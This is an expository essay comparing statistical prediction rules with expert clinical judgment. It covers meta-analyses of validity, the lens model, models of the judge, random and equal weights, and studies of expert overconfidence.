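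A rule can look more accurate than it is when it is tested on the same people used to set its weights. Kuncel and colleagues took particular care to correct for this, and gave two corrected figures. The higher one estimates how well a rule would do if the employer kept improving its weights as new results came in. The lower one is for a rule whose weights come from a single sample and never change.

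| Outcome | Samples | Rule, weights improved over time | Rule, weights fixed after one sample | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 9 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Promotion | 5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Results in job training | 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| College or graduate grades | 6 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 3 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The figures are validities, averaged over the samples. For job performance, the rule's lead is large under either correction. If scores follow a bell curve, candidates the rule places in the top half (validity 0.44) end up there 65 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for the experts (validity 0.28). Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, so the rule improves on it by about 15 percentage points and the experts by about nine.

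The rules' lead in predicting promotion disappears under the stricter correction. Their validity was 0.50 before any correction, so more than a quarter of it came from fitting the weights to one group of people. An employer with only a few dozen past promotions to fit the weights to should expect a result closer to a tie.

The other tie, for academic results such as faculty evaluations and finishing a degree, depends heavily on one small study. In 1964, Robertson and Hall found that faculty ratings of 38 students had a validity of 0.74, compared with 0.54 for a formula. Without those 38 students, the experts' average drops from 0.46 to 0.38, while the rules' average barely changes. The experts' average also includes the 23 students from Dawes's Oregon study. Neither sample is big enough to show whether professors predict academic results well.

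Kuncel and colleagues could not adjust for unreliable supervisor ratings or for employers and colleges mostly tracking the people they accepted. Both problems reduce correlations, so the true validities, and probably the gaps between them, are larger than those in the table.

### Weak studies and unrepresentative judges

Robert Holt, a psychologist who defended clinical judgment for decades, objected that many of the studies were poor and that their judges did not represent what good clinicians can do. His complaint about the judges has some basis, since Grove's team included studies whose judges had no experience of the task. A graduate student reading test profiles for a research project is a poor stand-in for a psychiatrist deciding about a patient on the ward.

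But in Grove's review, experienced judges didn't close the gap, which they should have done if the novices were responsible for the result. The rules also predicted job performance better than Kuncel's assessors did, even though the assessors were insiders. Grove and Meehl also respond to the clinician who says that the averages don't apply to him. They imagine 20 studies with five clinicians each, in which one or two of the hundred beat the formula, and argue that a clinician who has never scored his own predictions has no reason to think he is one of them. This is a fair argument, but it wouldn't answer a clinician who had kept score for years and beaten the formula.

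*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared*, an online notebook begun in 2004, raises a related doubt, which is that a stack of test profiles may not be the form in which clinicians are used to seeing problems. Other experiments suggest that people judge well when problems come in a familiar form. The notebook suggests comparing clinicians' normal judgments with rules on a representative sample of real cases. The studies of abdominal and chest pain come close to this, since doctors examined patients who had just arrived at their hospitals. The rule was far ahead in one study and barely ahead in the other, so realistic conditions may narrow the gap in some places, but they don't reliably reverse it.

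Flaws in the studies helped both sides. Clinicians benefited from extra information, and rules benefited when they were tested on the cases used to build them. Kuncel's figures for promotion show that this second flaw can account for the rule's whole lead. The old studies can't be corrected individually, but for job performance the rule still leads after the strictest correction available, and the biases in Grove's collection run in both directions.

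### Prediction as a part of clinical work

Grove and Meehl argue that choosing a treatment already involves a forecast, even though clinicians often say that their job is to change what happens to a patient, not to forecast it. A psychiatrist who prescribes a drug expects it to make recovery more likely, and would otherwise have no reason to prescribe it. Doing nothing is also a choice that rests on a forecast.

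The reply is correct but incomplete. Deciding whom to treat requires a forecast of how much treatment would change each patient's risk, and most of these studies involved a different kind of forecast. Suppose a clinic has one place left in a therapy program. One patient has a 60 percent chance of relapse, which therapy would lower to 55. Another has a 30 percent chance, which therapy would lower to 10. The place should go to the second patient, but a rule that predicts relapse would rank the first higher. According to the notebook, Sonja Starr made the same point about sentencing in a 2014 article in the *Stanford Law Review*. The risk that someone will offend again under present conditions is different from how much the sentence would change that risk.

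A good decision about treatment requires forecasting each person's outcome both with the treatment and without it. The parole and admissions studies scored only one forecast per person. They give some reason to expect that people would also be poor at combining facts into the other forecast, but they did not test this.

Nobody was trying to replace clinicians in much of their work, such as interviewing patients, either. Recht points out that readers have often thought Meehl was arguing for getting rid of clinicians, which Meehl denied in 1957 and again in 1986. He thought rules could take over one part of the job and leave clinicians more time for the rest.

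### Errors that differ in cost

A hit rate treats all mistakes as equal, and in medicine they seldom are. Suppose 100 patients with chest pain each have a 10 percent chance of a heart attack, and sending home a patient who is having one is 20 times as bad as admitting someone who isn't. A doctor who sends everyone home is right 90 percent of the time but misses ten heart attacks, which is as bad as 200 unnecessary admissions. Admitting everyone is the better decision, even though it is right only 10 percent of the time, because it leads to just 90 unnecessary admissions and no missed heart attacks.

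Some of clinicians' apparent inaccuracy may therefore be caution. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, considered missed diagnoses separately from false alarms. They found 31 studies of 13 medical conditions, with 46 comparisons between a diagnostic rule and doctors' judgment. In 36 comparisons, the rule and the doctors missed similar proportions of diagnoses. In two, the rule missed fewer, but only by labeling more people as ill. Sanders and colleagues concluded that diagnostic rules are rarely superior to doctors' judgment, and that the differences probably come from different thresholds for classifying a patient as ill.

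This is an exception to the general picture, in a task that doctors perform daily and often get quick feedback on. It does not show that doctors are better, and it does not rebut the main argument for rules, because the harm from each kind of error can be weighed separately from the forecast. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless admission, the hospital should admit anyone whose probability *p* of a heart attack satisfies 20*p* > 1 − *p*, which means anyone above about 5 percent. A rule that gives probabilities can be used with that cutoff or any other. A fair test would hold the doctors and the rule to the same cutoff, or compare how well each ranks the patients. Correlations do roughly the latter. The hit rates in Grove's collection do neither, which may partly explain some of the 63 wins.

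### Who gets the benefit of a tie

In nearly half of the studies Grove reviewed, experts and rules were about equally accurate. Grove and Meehl argue that these ties should count in favor of rules, because rules are usually cheaper. Based on staff time, Meehl estimated that a case conference at a Veterans Administration hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula under a psychologist's supervision.

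Grove and Meehl also give an example in which the clinician cost less than the computer. In the mid-1990s, a commercial computer report on a patient's MMPI profile cost about $30. A clinician paid $30 an hour needed 10 to 40 minutes to interpret the same profile, which cost $5 to $20. If the two were equally accurate, the clinician was the better value. When a doctor will examine the patient anyway, her opinion adds almost no cost.

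Recht adds that statistical rules have drawbacks besides expense. Practitioners who routinely defer to a program can lose the skill to judge without it, following rules is dull enough to make people careless, and the rules need upkeep. So when the two methods tie, it makes sense to compare their expense and drawbacks in the place where they will be used. The evidence directly supports a count of 63 studies favoring statistical prediction and eight favoring clinical judgment, with 65 undecided.

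### Recht's argument that the game is rigged

Recht thinks the studies were hardly needed, because the scoring method already determines which approach wins. He assumes that people with identical files get identical forecasts, and proves that the best forecast for each such group then depends only on how often the predicted event occurs in that group.

Suppose ten patients leave a psychiatric hospital, and their files record only whether each will live alone. Four of the five who will live alone are readmitted within a year, as is one of the five who will live with family. The penalty is again the Brier score.

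Within a group where a share *q* comes back, a forecast of *p* has an average penalty of

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*².

Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The second term depends only on the group, so no forecaster can reduce it. The first term is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise, so the best forecast is the group's own rate, 0.8 for patients living alone and 0.2 for the rest. The penalty is then 0.16 in each group and 0.16 overall. If a clinician is sure that everyone living alone will return and nobody else will, the forecasts are 1 and 0, and the penalty rises to 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20.

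With more kinds of file, the overall score is the average of the groups' penalties, weighted by group size. No group's forecast affects another's penalty, so the best total comes from making the best forecast for each group separately. A different penalty, such as one that penalizes misses more than false alarms, can move the best forecast away from *q*, but that forecast still depends only on *q* and the penalty. Recht calls this "metrical determinism," meaning that once people have agreed on a measure, it determines the best thing to do.

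Recht calls the game rigged because a problem with a short list of outcomes and facts in a standard form already suits a machine, so it is no surprise that a machine does well. Anything a good doctor or judge may contribute outside that list earns no credit. Recht also thinks that a bureaucracy has reason to care about the average, while the person affected by a decision has reason to care more about his own case.

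But the clinicians were judged by the same score, and the proof doesn't show whose forecasts will be closest to the best one. Suppose a crude points table gives patients living alone a 0.7 chance of returning and the others 0.3. It scores 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17, which beats the overconfident clinician's 0.20. But a clinician with a good sense of how often such patients return would say 0.8 and 0.2, score 0.16, and beat the table.

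Most of the rules that won these contests were also not the ones that the proof shows to be best. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow more than two million combinations, and he had only 3,000 men. Almost every combination had no men in it, so he could not look up a rate for each, and his tally groups men whose files have little in common. Wittman based his weights on an impression of earlier research. Such rules can be far from the best forecast, and Recht's proof does not explain why trained people who had the same files, and often more information, did no better. Part of the explanation is that people give different forecasts for identical files, whereas the proof assumes that identical files get identical forecasts.

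The proof also does not refute Allport, who held that each delinquent was already certain to offend again or certain not to. If the hospital's files recorded enough, each of the ten patients would be in a group of one, with a rate of either 0 or 1, and the best forecast would be perfect. But those rates are known only after the year is over. Forecasting requires groups large enough to include past cases, and Grove and Meehl note that even ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 groups. A clinician who thinks he can predict a single case better than the group's rate does is claiming to know the rate for a group with no past members. He may be right, and his score over many such cases would show whether he is.

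### When new cases differ from old ones

The proof identifies the best forecast in hindsight, using the outcomes of the same people being scored. It applies to next year's patients only if they resemble last year's. Suppose the hospital starts sending a nurse to visit patients who live alone, and their return rate drops from 0.8 to 0.4. The old table still gives 0.8, so its penalty for that group is now 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40. Someone who knew nothing about the patients and forecast 0.5 for all of them would get a penalty of 0.25. A clinician who had heard about the visits and lowered her forecasts would also beat the table.

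Recht answers that the rule should include any new information the clinician has, and in principle the table could be adjusted. But until some patients have gone through a year of visits, there is nothing to count, so someone has to judge how far to lower the 0.8.

Researchers disagree about how often this matters in practice. Grove and Meehl address clinicians who refuse to use a formula from another hospital because their own patients are different. They argue that if a formula has been 20 percent more accurate than clinicians in several places, it could lose 10 percent in accuracy at a new hospital and still be ahead. The clinicians also learned their habits in other hospitals, with other patients. And a clerk can check the formula by tallying its successes over the next few hundred cases. Kuncel and colleagues make a similar argument about hiring. They say that the main parts of a manager's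 job have changed little since the 1950s, and that they know of no case in which a fact that used to predict success began to predict failure.

Recht is more worried, citing research showing that statistical rules lose accuracy quickly unless someone keeps refitting them. Technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems for this reason, while risk scores in medicine may go unchanged for decades even though they stop working well within years. These positions can be reconciled, because a rule with a large lead can survive a moderate change, and routine work supplies new outcomes that show when the lead has gone. Both depend on new cases staying fairly similar to earlier ones and on results continuing to come in.

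Where neither holds, Grove and Meehl's remedy is unavailable, because a clerk doesn't have a few hundred cases to tally. Recht thinks that if outcomes bear no relation to past experience, neither the clinician nor the actuary can predict them. The clinician might still guess better if she understands what causes the outcome and the same causes apply to the new cases. We can't learn from the pooled reviews how often that happens, because researchers needed known outcomes to score every study in them.

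## Why consistent rules win, and how to build one without outcome data

Experts lose to rules partly because they are inconsistent. A psychologist who rates the same test profile in March and again in June may well give it different scores. In the 1960s, psychologists found a way to calculate how much this inconsistency reduces accuracy, separately from other sources of error.

### The lens model

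Their method builds on an idea the psychologist Egon Brunswik set out in 1952. An admissions officer can't observe how an applicant will do in graduate school. She sees only cues, such as test scores, grades and letters, which stand between her and the outcome like a lens. Each cue has some relation to the outcome, and she gives each some weight. The better her weights match the real relations, the more accurate she can be.

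In 1964 Ledyard Tucker turned this into an equation. An analyst fits two weighted sums to the same cues. One comes as close as possible to the outcomes, and the other comes as close as possible to the expert's judgments. The expert's accuracy is then

*r*ₐ = *G* *R*ₑ *R*ₛ + *C* √(1 − *R*ₑ²) √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

| Symbol | Name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *r*ₐ | Accuracy | Correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes (the validity) |
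| *R*ₑ | Predictability | Correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that fits them best |
| *R*ₛ | Consistency | Correlation between the judgments and the weighted sum that fits them best |
| *G* | Matching | Correlation between the two weighted sums |
| *C* | Unmodeled knowledge | Correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained |

To derive the equation, we scale outcomes and judgments to variance 1 and split each into a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder. The fitting method guarantees that the remainders are uncorrelated with every cue, and so with both sums. The correlation between outcomes and judgments is therefore the covariance of the two sums plus the covariance of the two remainders. The sums have standard deviations *R*ₑ and *R*ₛ and correlation *G*, so their covariance is the first term. The covariance of the remainders, whose correlation is *C*, is the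 second.

Suppose the admissions officer weights the cues fairly well (*G* = 0.8), the cues are moderately informative (*R*ₑ = 0.6), she is somewhat erratic (*R*ₛ = 0.7), and she has no unmodeled knowledge (*C* = 0). Her accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.34. If she applied the same weights to every applicant, *R*ₛ would be 1 and her accuracy would rise to 0.48, without her learning anything new about graduate students. To reach 0.48 without becoming more consistent, she would need a *C* of about 0.25.

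The name "consistency" is slightly misleading. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) describes it as the extent to which a physician reaches the same judgment from the same information, but *R*ₛ measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the judgments. A doctor who always worries about fever in patients over 70, and never in younger ones, would reach the same judgment every time but still score below 1. If she is right to treat older patients differently, *C* will be positive. A low *R*ₛ is therefore a sign of lost accuracy only when *C* is also low.

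*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) compiles these quantities for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering about 320,000 judgments. The version published in 2008 covers 249 tasks, so its averages may differ a little.

| Average | All tasks | Novices (200 tasks) | Experts (27 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Matching | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
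| Predictability | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Unmodeled knowledge | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Matching × predictability | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

An accuracy of 0.55 is far better than most clinicians achieved in the earlier comparisons. But 208 of the tasks were laboratory exercises, often with only two or three cues, and most let people practice. People usually weighted the cues about right, though less so with more than three cues, where matching averaged 0.71. Across tasks, accuracy correlated more strongly with matching and consistency than with predictability.

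The experts were less accurate than the novices, but they worked on different and less predictable tasks. Once Karelaia and Hogarth allowed for this, experts were about as accurate as novices and somewhat more consistent.

### The model of the judge

One remedy for inconsistency is to replace the expert with a formula fitted to the expert's past judgments, called a model of the judge. The formula applies the expert's own weights consistently. Henry Wallace, later US vice president, suggested something similar for corn judges in 1923.

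Suppose a professor has rated 200 applicants. An analyst finds the weights on test scores, grades and letters that best reproduce those ratings, then uses them in a formula to rate later applicants. The formula keeps the professor's usual weighting but not the effects of a headache or of reading three brilliant applications in a row. In the lens model, this sets *R*ₛ to 1 and loses any knowledge of the professor's that a weighted sum can't express, so the validity becomes *G* × *R*ₑ. Psychologists call this method "bootstrapping". It requires no data on how applicants turned out, and it is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique of the same name.

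In an early study, Nancy Wiggins and Eileen Kohen asked 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois to predict the first-year grades of 90 others from ten facts about each. Dawes reports that a model built to copy each student's predictions was more accurate than the student in all 80 cases. In Goldberg's study of psychiatric patients, the models were more accurate than 26 of the 29 clinicians they copied, but they raised the average validity only from 0.28 to 0.31.

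The best-known exception came from banking. In 1976 Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to judge which 30 of 60 companies would go bankrupt within three years, using five financial ratios that the officers had requested. On average the officers classified 74 percent of the companies correctly, and models of their judgments classified 72 percent. Individually, 77 percent of the officers did better than their own models. Libby suggested that skilled people predicting a clear-cut outcome might not benefit from the method.

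Goldberg reanalyzed the data and blamed the scale of the ratios. Suppose most companies have between one and three dollars of assets for every dollar they owe, and a few have 10 or 40. A loan officer will regard both 10 and 40 as very safe. A weighted sum counts the ratio of 40 four times as much as the ratio of 10, so it copies the officer badly. After Goldberg rescaled the ratios to remove such extremes and fitted the models again, 72 percent of the models beat their officers.

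Rescaling skewed numbers is routine, but Goldberg did it after seeing Libby's result, and a finding that reverses when the scale changes is weak evidence for either side. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, classified 80 percent of the companies correctly, and only nine of the 43 officers did better. If that ratio was chosen from the five because it did best on these 60 companies, the 80 percent overstates how well it would classify others.

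Later reviews suggest that models of experts have a much smaller advantage over the people they model than models of students do. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies in which the judges received no feedback. The models' validity exceeded the judges' by 0.07 on average, by 0.12 for novices and by only 0.03 for experts. The confidence interval for experts ran from −0.07 to 0.10, so the true difference could be zero. Kaufmann and Wittmann count 42 of 52 tasks in the models' favor, but their listed results, rounded to two decimals, include 35 gains, six ties and 11 losses.

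Karelaia and Hogarth's averages show a similar pattern. A formula fitted to novices' judgments would outperform the novices by about 0.11, while one fitted to experts' judgments would outperform the experts by 0.01 or 0.02. A likely reason for the smaller gain is that the formula loses the experts' unmodeled knowledge, which averaged 0.17. Some of that knowledge may be facts that the researchers did not record, in which case the experts had more information than their models. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated these gains from the lens model and did not test the formulas on new cases, which could make the formulas look slightly better than they are.

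A recent project copies experts with language models instead of weighted sums. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, interviewed specialists about how they assess AI-written answers on news topics, turned their reasoning into written standards, and built automated judges to apply them. On a test set of 159 answers, the judge of political neutrality had an F1 score of 0.86 against the experts' agreed verdicts. (F1 combines how often a label is right with how many of the true cases it catches, and 1 is perfect.)

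This is only partly a modern model of the judge, because the standards came mainly from interviews. A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so perfect consistency isn't guaranteed. Goldfarb and colleagues compared the automated judges only with expert consensus, which they acknowledge is not the same as truth. Their results are good evidence that the automated judges imitate the experts, but don't show whether they are more accurate than the experts. Goldberg could test this because he had the patients' diagnoses.

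### Random and equal weights

Dawes first thought these models succeeded because experts follow sound principles but apply them poorly, and a formula keeps the principles without the lapses. He retracted this explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong." He had begun to wonder whether the expert's weights contributed anything, and asked a research assistant to try random weights.

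The assistant kept only the direction of each cue, so that a higher score always counted toward the outcome it was supposed to predict. He drew the size of each weight at random from a bell curve and removed any minus sign. For each task he made 10,000 such formulas and averaged their validities. The table in Dawes's 1979 article compares these averages with the validities of the other methods.

| Task | Average judge | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, cross-validated | Fitted weights, same cases |
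|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given | 0.97 |

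In the ellipse task, people estimated the value of shapes from their size, elongation and grayness, and learned the correct value after each attempt.

Random weights beat the average judge in four tasks and tied in the ellipse task. They beat the models of the judges in three tasks and lost to them in two. A formula with random weights and a model of a judge are both perfectly consistent, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the weights. On the whole, the judges' weights were no better than random ones, so most of the models' advantage over the judges must have come from consistency.

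The table is weaker evidence than it looks. The Illinois and Oregon students judged the same 90 people, the figure for the Oregon admissions committee rests on 23 students, and the ellipse task is a laboratory puzzle. The psychiatric task is the most substantial, but equal weights beat the average clinician there by only 0.06.

Fitted weights were also clearly better than equal weights in the psychiatric task. That task had 861 patients and 11 cues, or 78 patients per cue, compared with nine students per cue in the grades tasks. Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per cue to beat equal weights in new cases.

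Choosing which scales to include also raised validity above 0.34. Goldberg's formula, which also weights its scales equally, uses only five of the 11 and reaches 0.44, most of the way to the validity of the fitted weights.

### Why the exact weights matter so little

Dawes gives a formula for the validity of an equal-weight sum, which can be derived in a few steps. The outcome and each of *m* cues are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, and every cue is oriented so that higher scores go with higher outcomes. The cues' correlations with the outcome are *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, and *r̄* is the average correlation among the cues.

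The covariance of the sum with the outcome is *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ. The variance of the sum is *m*, one unit for each cue, plus *r̄* for each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ways of pairing a cue with a different one. Dividing the covariance by the sum's standard deviation gives the validity:

(*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₘ) / √(*m* + *m*(*m* − 1)*r̄*).

If three cues each correlate 0.30 with the outcome and 0.20 with one another, their sum correlates 0.90 / √(3 + 6 × 0.20) = 0.90 / √4.2 = 0.44 with the outcome. If scores follow a bell curve, people in the top half on one cue end up in the top half on the outcome 60 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for people in the top half on the sum. The gain is smaller when the cues overlap more. The sum's correlation with the outcome would be only 0.35 if the cues correlated 0.60 with one another, and 0.52 if they were uncorrelated.

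The three cues in this example are equally useful, so equal weights are the best possible. When cues differ in usefulness, equal weights are no longer ideal but often come close. Suppose the best formula is 2*X* + *Y*, where *X* and *Y* are unrelated cues on a standard scale, and someone uses *X* + *Y* instead. The two sums correlate

(2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / √(5 × 2) = 0.95.

The equal-weight sum and the best weighted sum put about 90 percent of all pairs of people in the same order. The validity of any weighted sum equals its correlation with the best sum times the best sum's validity. This product is *G* × *R*ₑ in the lens model. If the best sum has a validity of 0.50, the equal-weight sum has a validity of 0.47.

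If the best sum is 2*X* + *Y* and someone reverses the weights to get *X* + 2*Y*, the two sums still correlate 0.80 when *X* and *Y* are uncorrelated. They correlate 0.93 when *X* and *Y* correlate 0.50 with each other, as many useful cues do. Dawes borrows the term "flat maximum" for the fact that validity hardly changes as the weights vary near their best values.

The choice of weights matters more when one cue should count far more than the other, or when the cues are negatively correlated. If the best weight for *X* is ten times that for *Y*, the equally weighted sum correlates only 0.77 with the best one. When *X* and *Y* correlate −0.50, the sum with backward weights correlates only 0.50 with the best one. Such negative correlations can occur among people already selected, because a student admitted despite poor grades usually had something else in her favor, such as high test scores.

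A plain sum often does well even when cues interact. The true value of the ellipses was *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, where *i*, *j* and *k* stood for the three features. Every term is a product, yet an equal-weight sum correlated 0.97 with the true value. The main requirement is that a higher score on a given cue always predicts a higher value, or always a lower one, whatever the other cues are.

Measurement error also helps a simple sum of scores predict well. Suppose students succeed only if their ability and motivation both exceed some minimum. Tests measure both imperfectly, so a student who scores just above both minimums may actually fall below one. A student who scores just above one and far above the other is more likely to succeed. So the strict requirement becomes a gradual trade-off between test scores, which a sum approximates well.

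### Psychologists and random weights in hiring

Many of Dawes's judges were students, and he reported only the average result of the random formulas. Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the comparison with professionals who had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs. One sample came from a financial services company and two from a food retailer.

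The assessors were psychologists with doctorates and training in this kind of work. The candidates went through interviews, group discussions, a simulated in-tray of paperwork, and tests of personality and mental ability. A psychologist then rated each candidate on seven qualities, such as leadership and communication, and mentally combined the seven ratings into an overall rating of fit with the job. The outcome was a supervisor's rating of the candidate's performance.

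Yu and Kuncel drew seven random positive weights, applied them to every candidate's ratings in a sample, and calculated the validity. They did this 10,000 times. They then ran another 10,000 simulations in which they drew new weights for each candidate, as if the assessor weighted the ratings differently each time.

| | Financial company (231 candidates) | Retailer, 1980s (195) | Retailer, 1990s (421) |
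|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall rating | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate, average | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Constant random weights, average | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Simple sum | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Fitted weights, same cases | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Simulations in which constant random weights beat the psychologists | 77% | 100% | 100% |

At the retailer, the psychologists predicted about as well as a formula whose weights changed at random from one candidate to the next. Using the same random weights for every candidate roughly doubled the validity. The cues in the formula were the psychologists' own ratings, so their observations of the candidates contained useful information that they largely failed to use in their overall ratings.

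The percentages in the last row show how much the result depends on the choice of random weights, not how much it might change with other candidates. At the financial company, the averages were 0.18 and 0.17, which is a tie. The differences at the retailer are much larger and appear in two separate samples, though both came from the same firm.

Some of the inconsistency may also come from differences between psychologists, each of whom could have had a steady policy. Yu and Kuncel couldn't score the psychologists individually because the financial company used 26 of them for 231 candidates, or about nine candidates each. Both kinds of inconsistency reduce accuracy when a company compares candidates seen by different assessors, but if the psychologists differ only from each other, agreeing on common weights could be enough to fix the problem.

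### Rules for outcomes that nobody can measure

Dawes mainly applied these findings to decisions where nobody can fit weights, such as when a graduate school wants to admit people who will have fulfilling careers. He thought the school could add up a few sensible cues, although many people conclude that it has to rely on judgment. He proposed test scores for intelligence, grades for past accomplishment, and letters of recommendation for the ability to impress colleagues.

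Dawes describes making up such a rule in a bar. A physician asked whether one of his crude formulas could predict how well the physician and his wife got along, and Dawes thought of subtracting how often a couple argued from how often they made love. A colleague already had records of both for 42 couples. Only 2 of the 30 couples who called themselves happy argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did.

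In two later groups, of 27 and 28 people, the difference correlated 0.40 and 0.81 with ratings of happiness. The higher figure may be inflated, because people in that study rated their happiness after keeping the tally, and one decided to divorce after seeing it. But the rule worked even though Dawes had chosen the cues, their directions and their equal weights by common sense, without using the couples' outcomes.

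Consistent rules should keep their advantage even when the outcome can't be measured, because erratic weighting adds noise to a judgment whatever the outcome is. Critics object that success with measurable outcomes proves nothing about unmeasurable ones. Dawes replies that they have given no reason to expect judges to catch up with rules on distant or vague outcomes, which are usually harder for everyone to predict. His reply is partly convincing, but knowledge of which cues matter may not carry over. People knew that good students tend to get good grades later because teachers had watched it happen for generations. Where nobody has seen the outcome, experts may be wrong about the cues, and a rule built on their advice will repeat the mistake in every case.

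In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which flatten on impact. They argued that the old bullets too often left a wounded person able to shoot back. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that the new bullets would cause far worse injuries. Each side brought in ballistics experts to support its favored bullet.

The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman split the choice of a bullet into two questions. They first asked the policymakers what a bullet should accomplish, and settled on three considerations: the chance that a person hit in the torso could not return fire, the chance of serious injury, and the danger to bystanders. They then had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each consideration, but not decide which bullet was best. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight the three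 considerations, so Hammond and Adelman weighted them equally.

The procedure identified a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them seriously or endanger bystanders. It was less likely to cause injury than the hollow-point bullet the department had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it, and the police adopted it.

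Rating the bullets separately on each consideration probably mattered more than using equal weights. In the ratings, stopping power depended mainly on the width of the entry wound, while serious injury and danger to bystanders depended mainly on how far the bullet penetrated. A bullet could therefore be more effective without being more harmful, which both sides had assumed was impossible. A bullet that is better than the old one on every count scores higher than the old one under any positive weights. Dawes notes that only eight bullets were not clearly inferior to some other bullet, so any reasonable weighting would have chosen one of those eight.

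Among the eight, the choice of weights could matter. The ratings for serious injury and danger to bystanders were almost identical, so equal weights in effect counted safety twice and gave it about two-thirds of the total. Suppose bullet A scores 1.0 for stopping power and −0.4 on each of the two safety ratings, while bullet B scores 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. With equal weights, B wins by 0.8 to 0.2. If the council had treated safety as a single consideration, A would have won by 0.6 to 0.5. Giving safety twice the weight of stopping power may be good policy, but the council should choose it knowingly.

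The Denver case shows that people who disagree about a decision can sometimes agree on a procedure for making it. Their agreement is not evidence that the rule predicted anything correctly, and Dawes reports no later count of injuries or of officers shot by people they had already hit.

### What such a rule still needs

People who know the subject have to choose relevant cues for a rule built without outcome data. A useless cue makes the rule predict less well. Adding a fourth cue that correlates 0.20 with each of the three in the earlier example, but not at all with the outcome, lowers the validity of the sum from 0.44 to 0.36. It is therefore better to use a few cues that someone can defend than everything on file.

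The direction of each cue matters more than its weight. If someone subtracts one of the three useful cues by mistake, the validity drops to 0.19, which is worse than using any one of them alone. A cue whose best value lies in the middle has no single direction, so it has to be recoded before it goes into the sum. Blood pressure, for example, is dangerous when it is very low or very high, so it is recoded as the distance from a healthy pressure.

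The cues also have to be on a common scale. Dawes compares an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so grades barely affect the total. Suppose applicants average 650 on the test, with a standard deviation of 60, and 3.5 in grades, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first applicant is 1.67 standard deviations above average on the test and 1 below in grades, for a total of 0.67. The second is 0.5 above on the test and 1 above in grades, for a total of 1.5, and now ranks first.

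Calculating the averages and spreads requires a group of similar cases, but not their outcomes. For the first case of its kind, someone has to define the scale by judgment, for example by writing down in advance what would earn a 2 or an 8 on each cue. Extreme values also need attention, as with Libby's financial ratios.

Even a well-built rule of this kind gives only a ranking. William Remus and L. O. Jenicke objected in 1978 that correlations do not reflect the consequences of wrong decisions, and Dawes answered that most social choices involve picking the best of several options, for which a ranking is enough. That is true of filling 20 places in a graduate program or choosing among eight bullets, but a ranking cannot show whether a single option is good enough. A total of 1.5 means that an applicant ranks above most others, but without outcome data there is no way to convert that total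 into a probability that she will succeed.

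## When experience, feedback or testing makes expert judgment reliable

When no rule can supply a probability, people often have to ask an expert, and they tend to believe experts who sound confident and have many years of experience. Researchers have studied how closely confidence and experience correlate with accuracy.

In 1965 the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave 32 people the case history of "Joseph Kidd", a 29-year-old war veteran who worked in a floral decorating studio. Eight were clinical psychologists, 18 were graduate students in psychology and six were undergraduates. They read the history in four parts, which covered Kidd's current job, then his childhood, college years and army service. After each part they answered the same questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Each question had five possible answers, so random guessing would get about 20 percent right.

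Plous's *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* describes a study in which psychologists and students answered 26 percent of the questions correctly after reading the first part of the material, but thought they had 33 percent right. As they read on, their confidence grew but their accuracy did not improve significantly. By the end, more than 90 percent were overconfident. The psychologists' ratings did not differ significantly from the students'.

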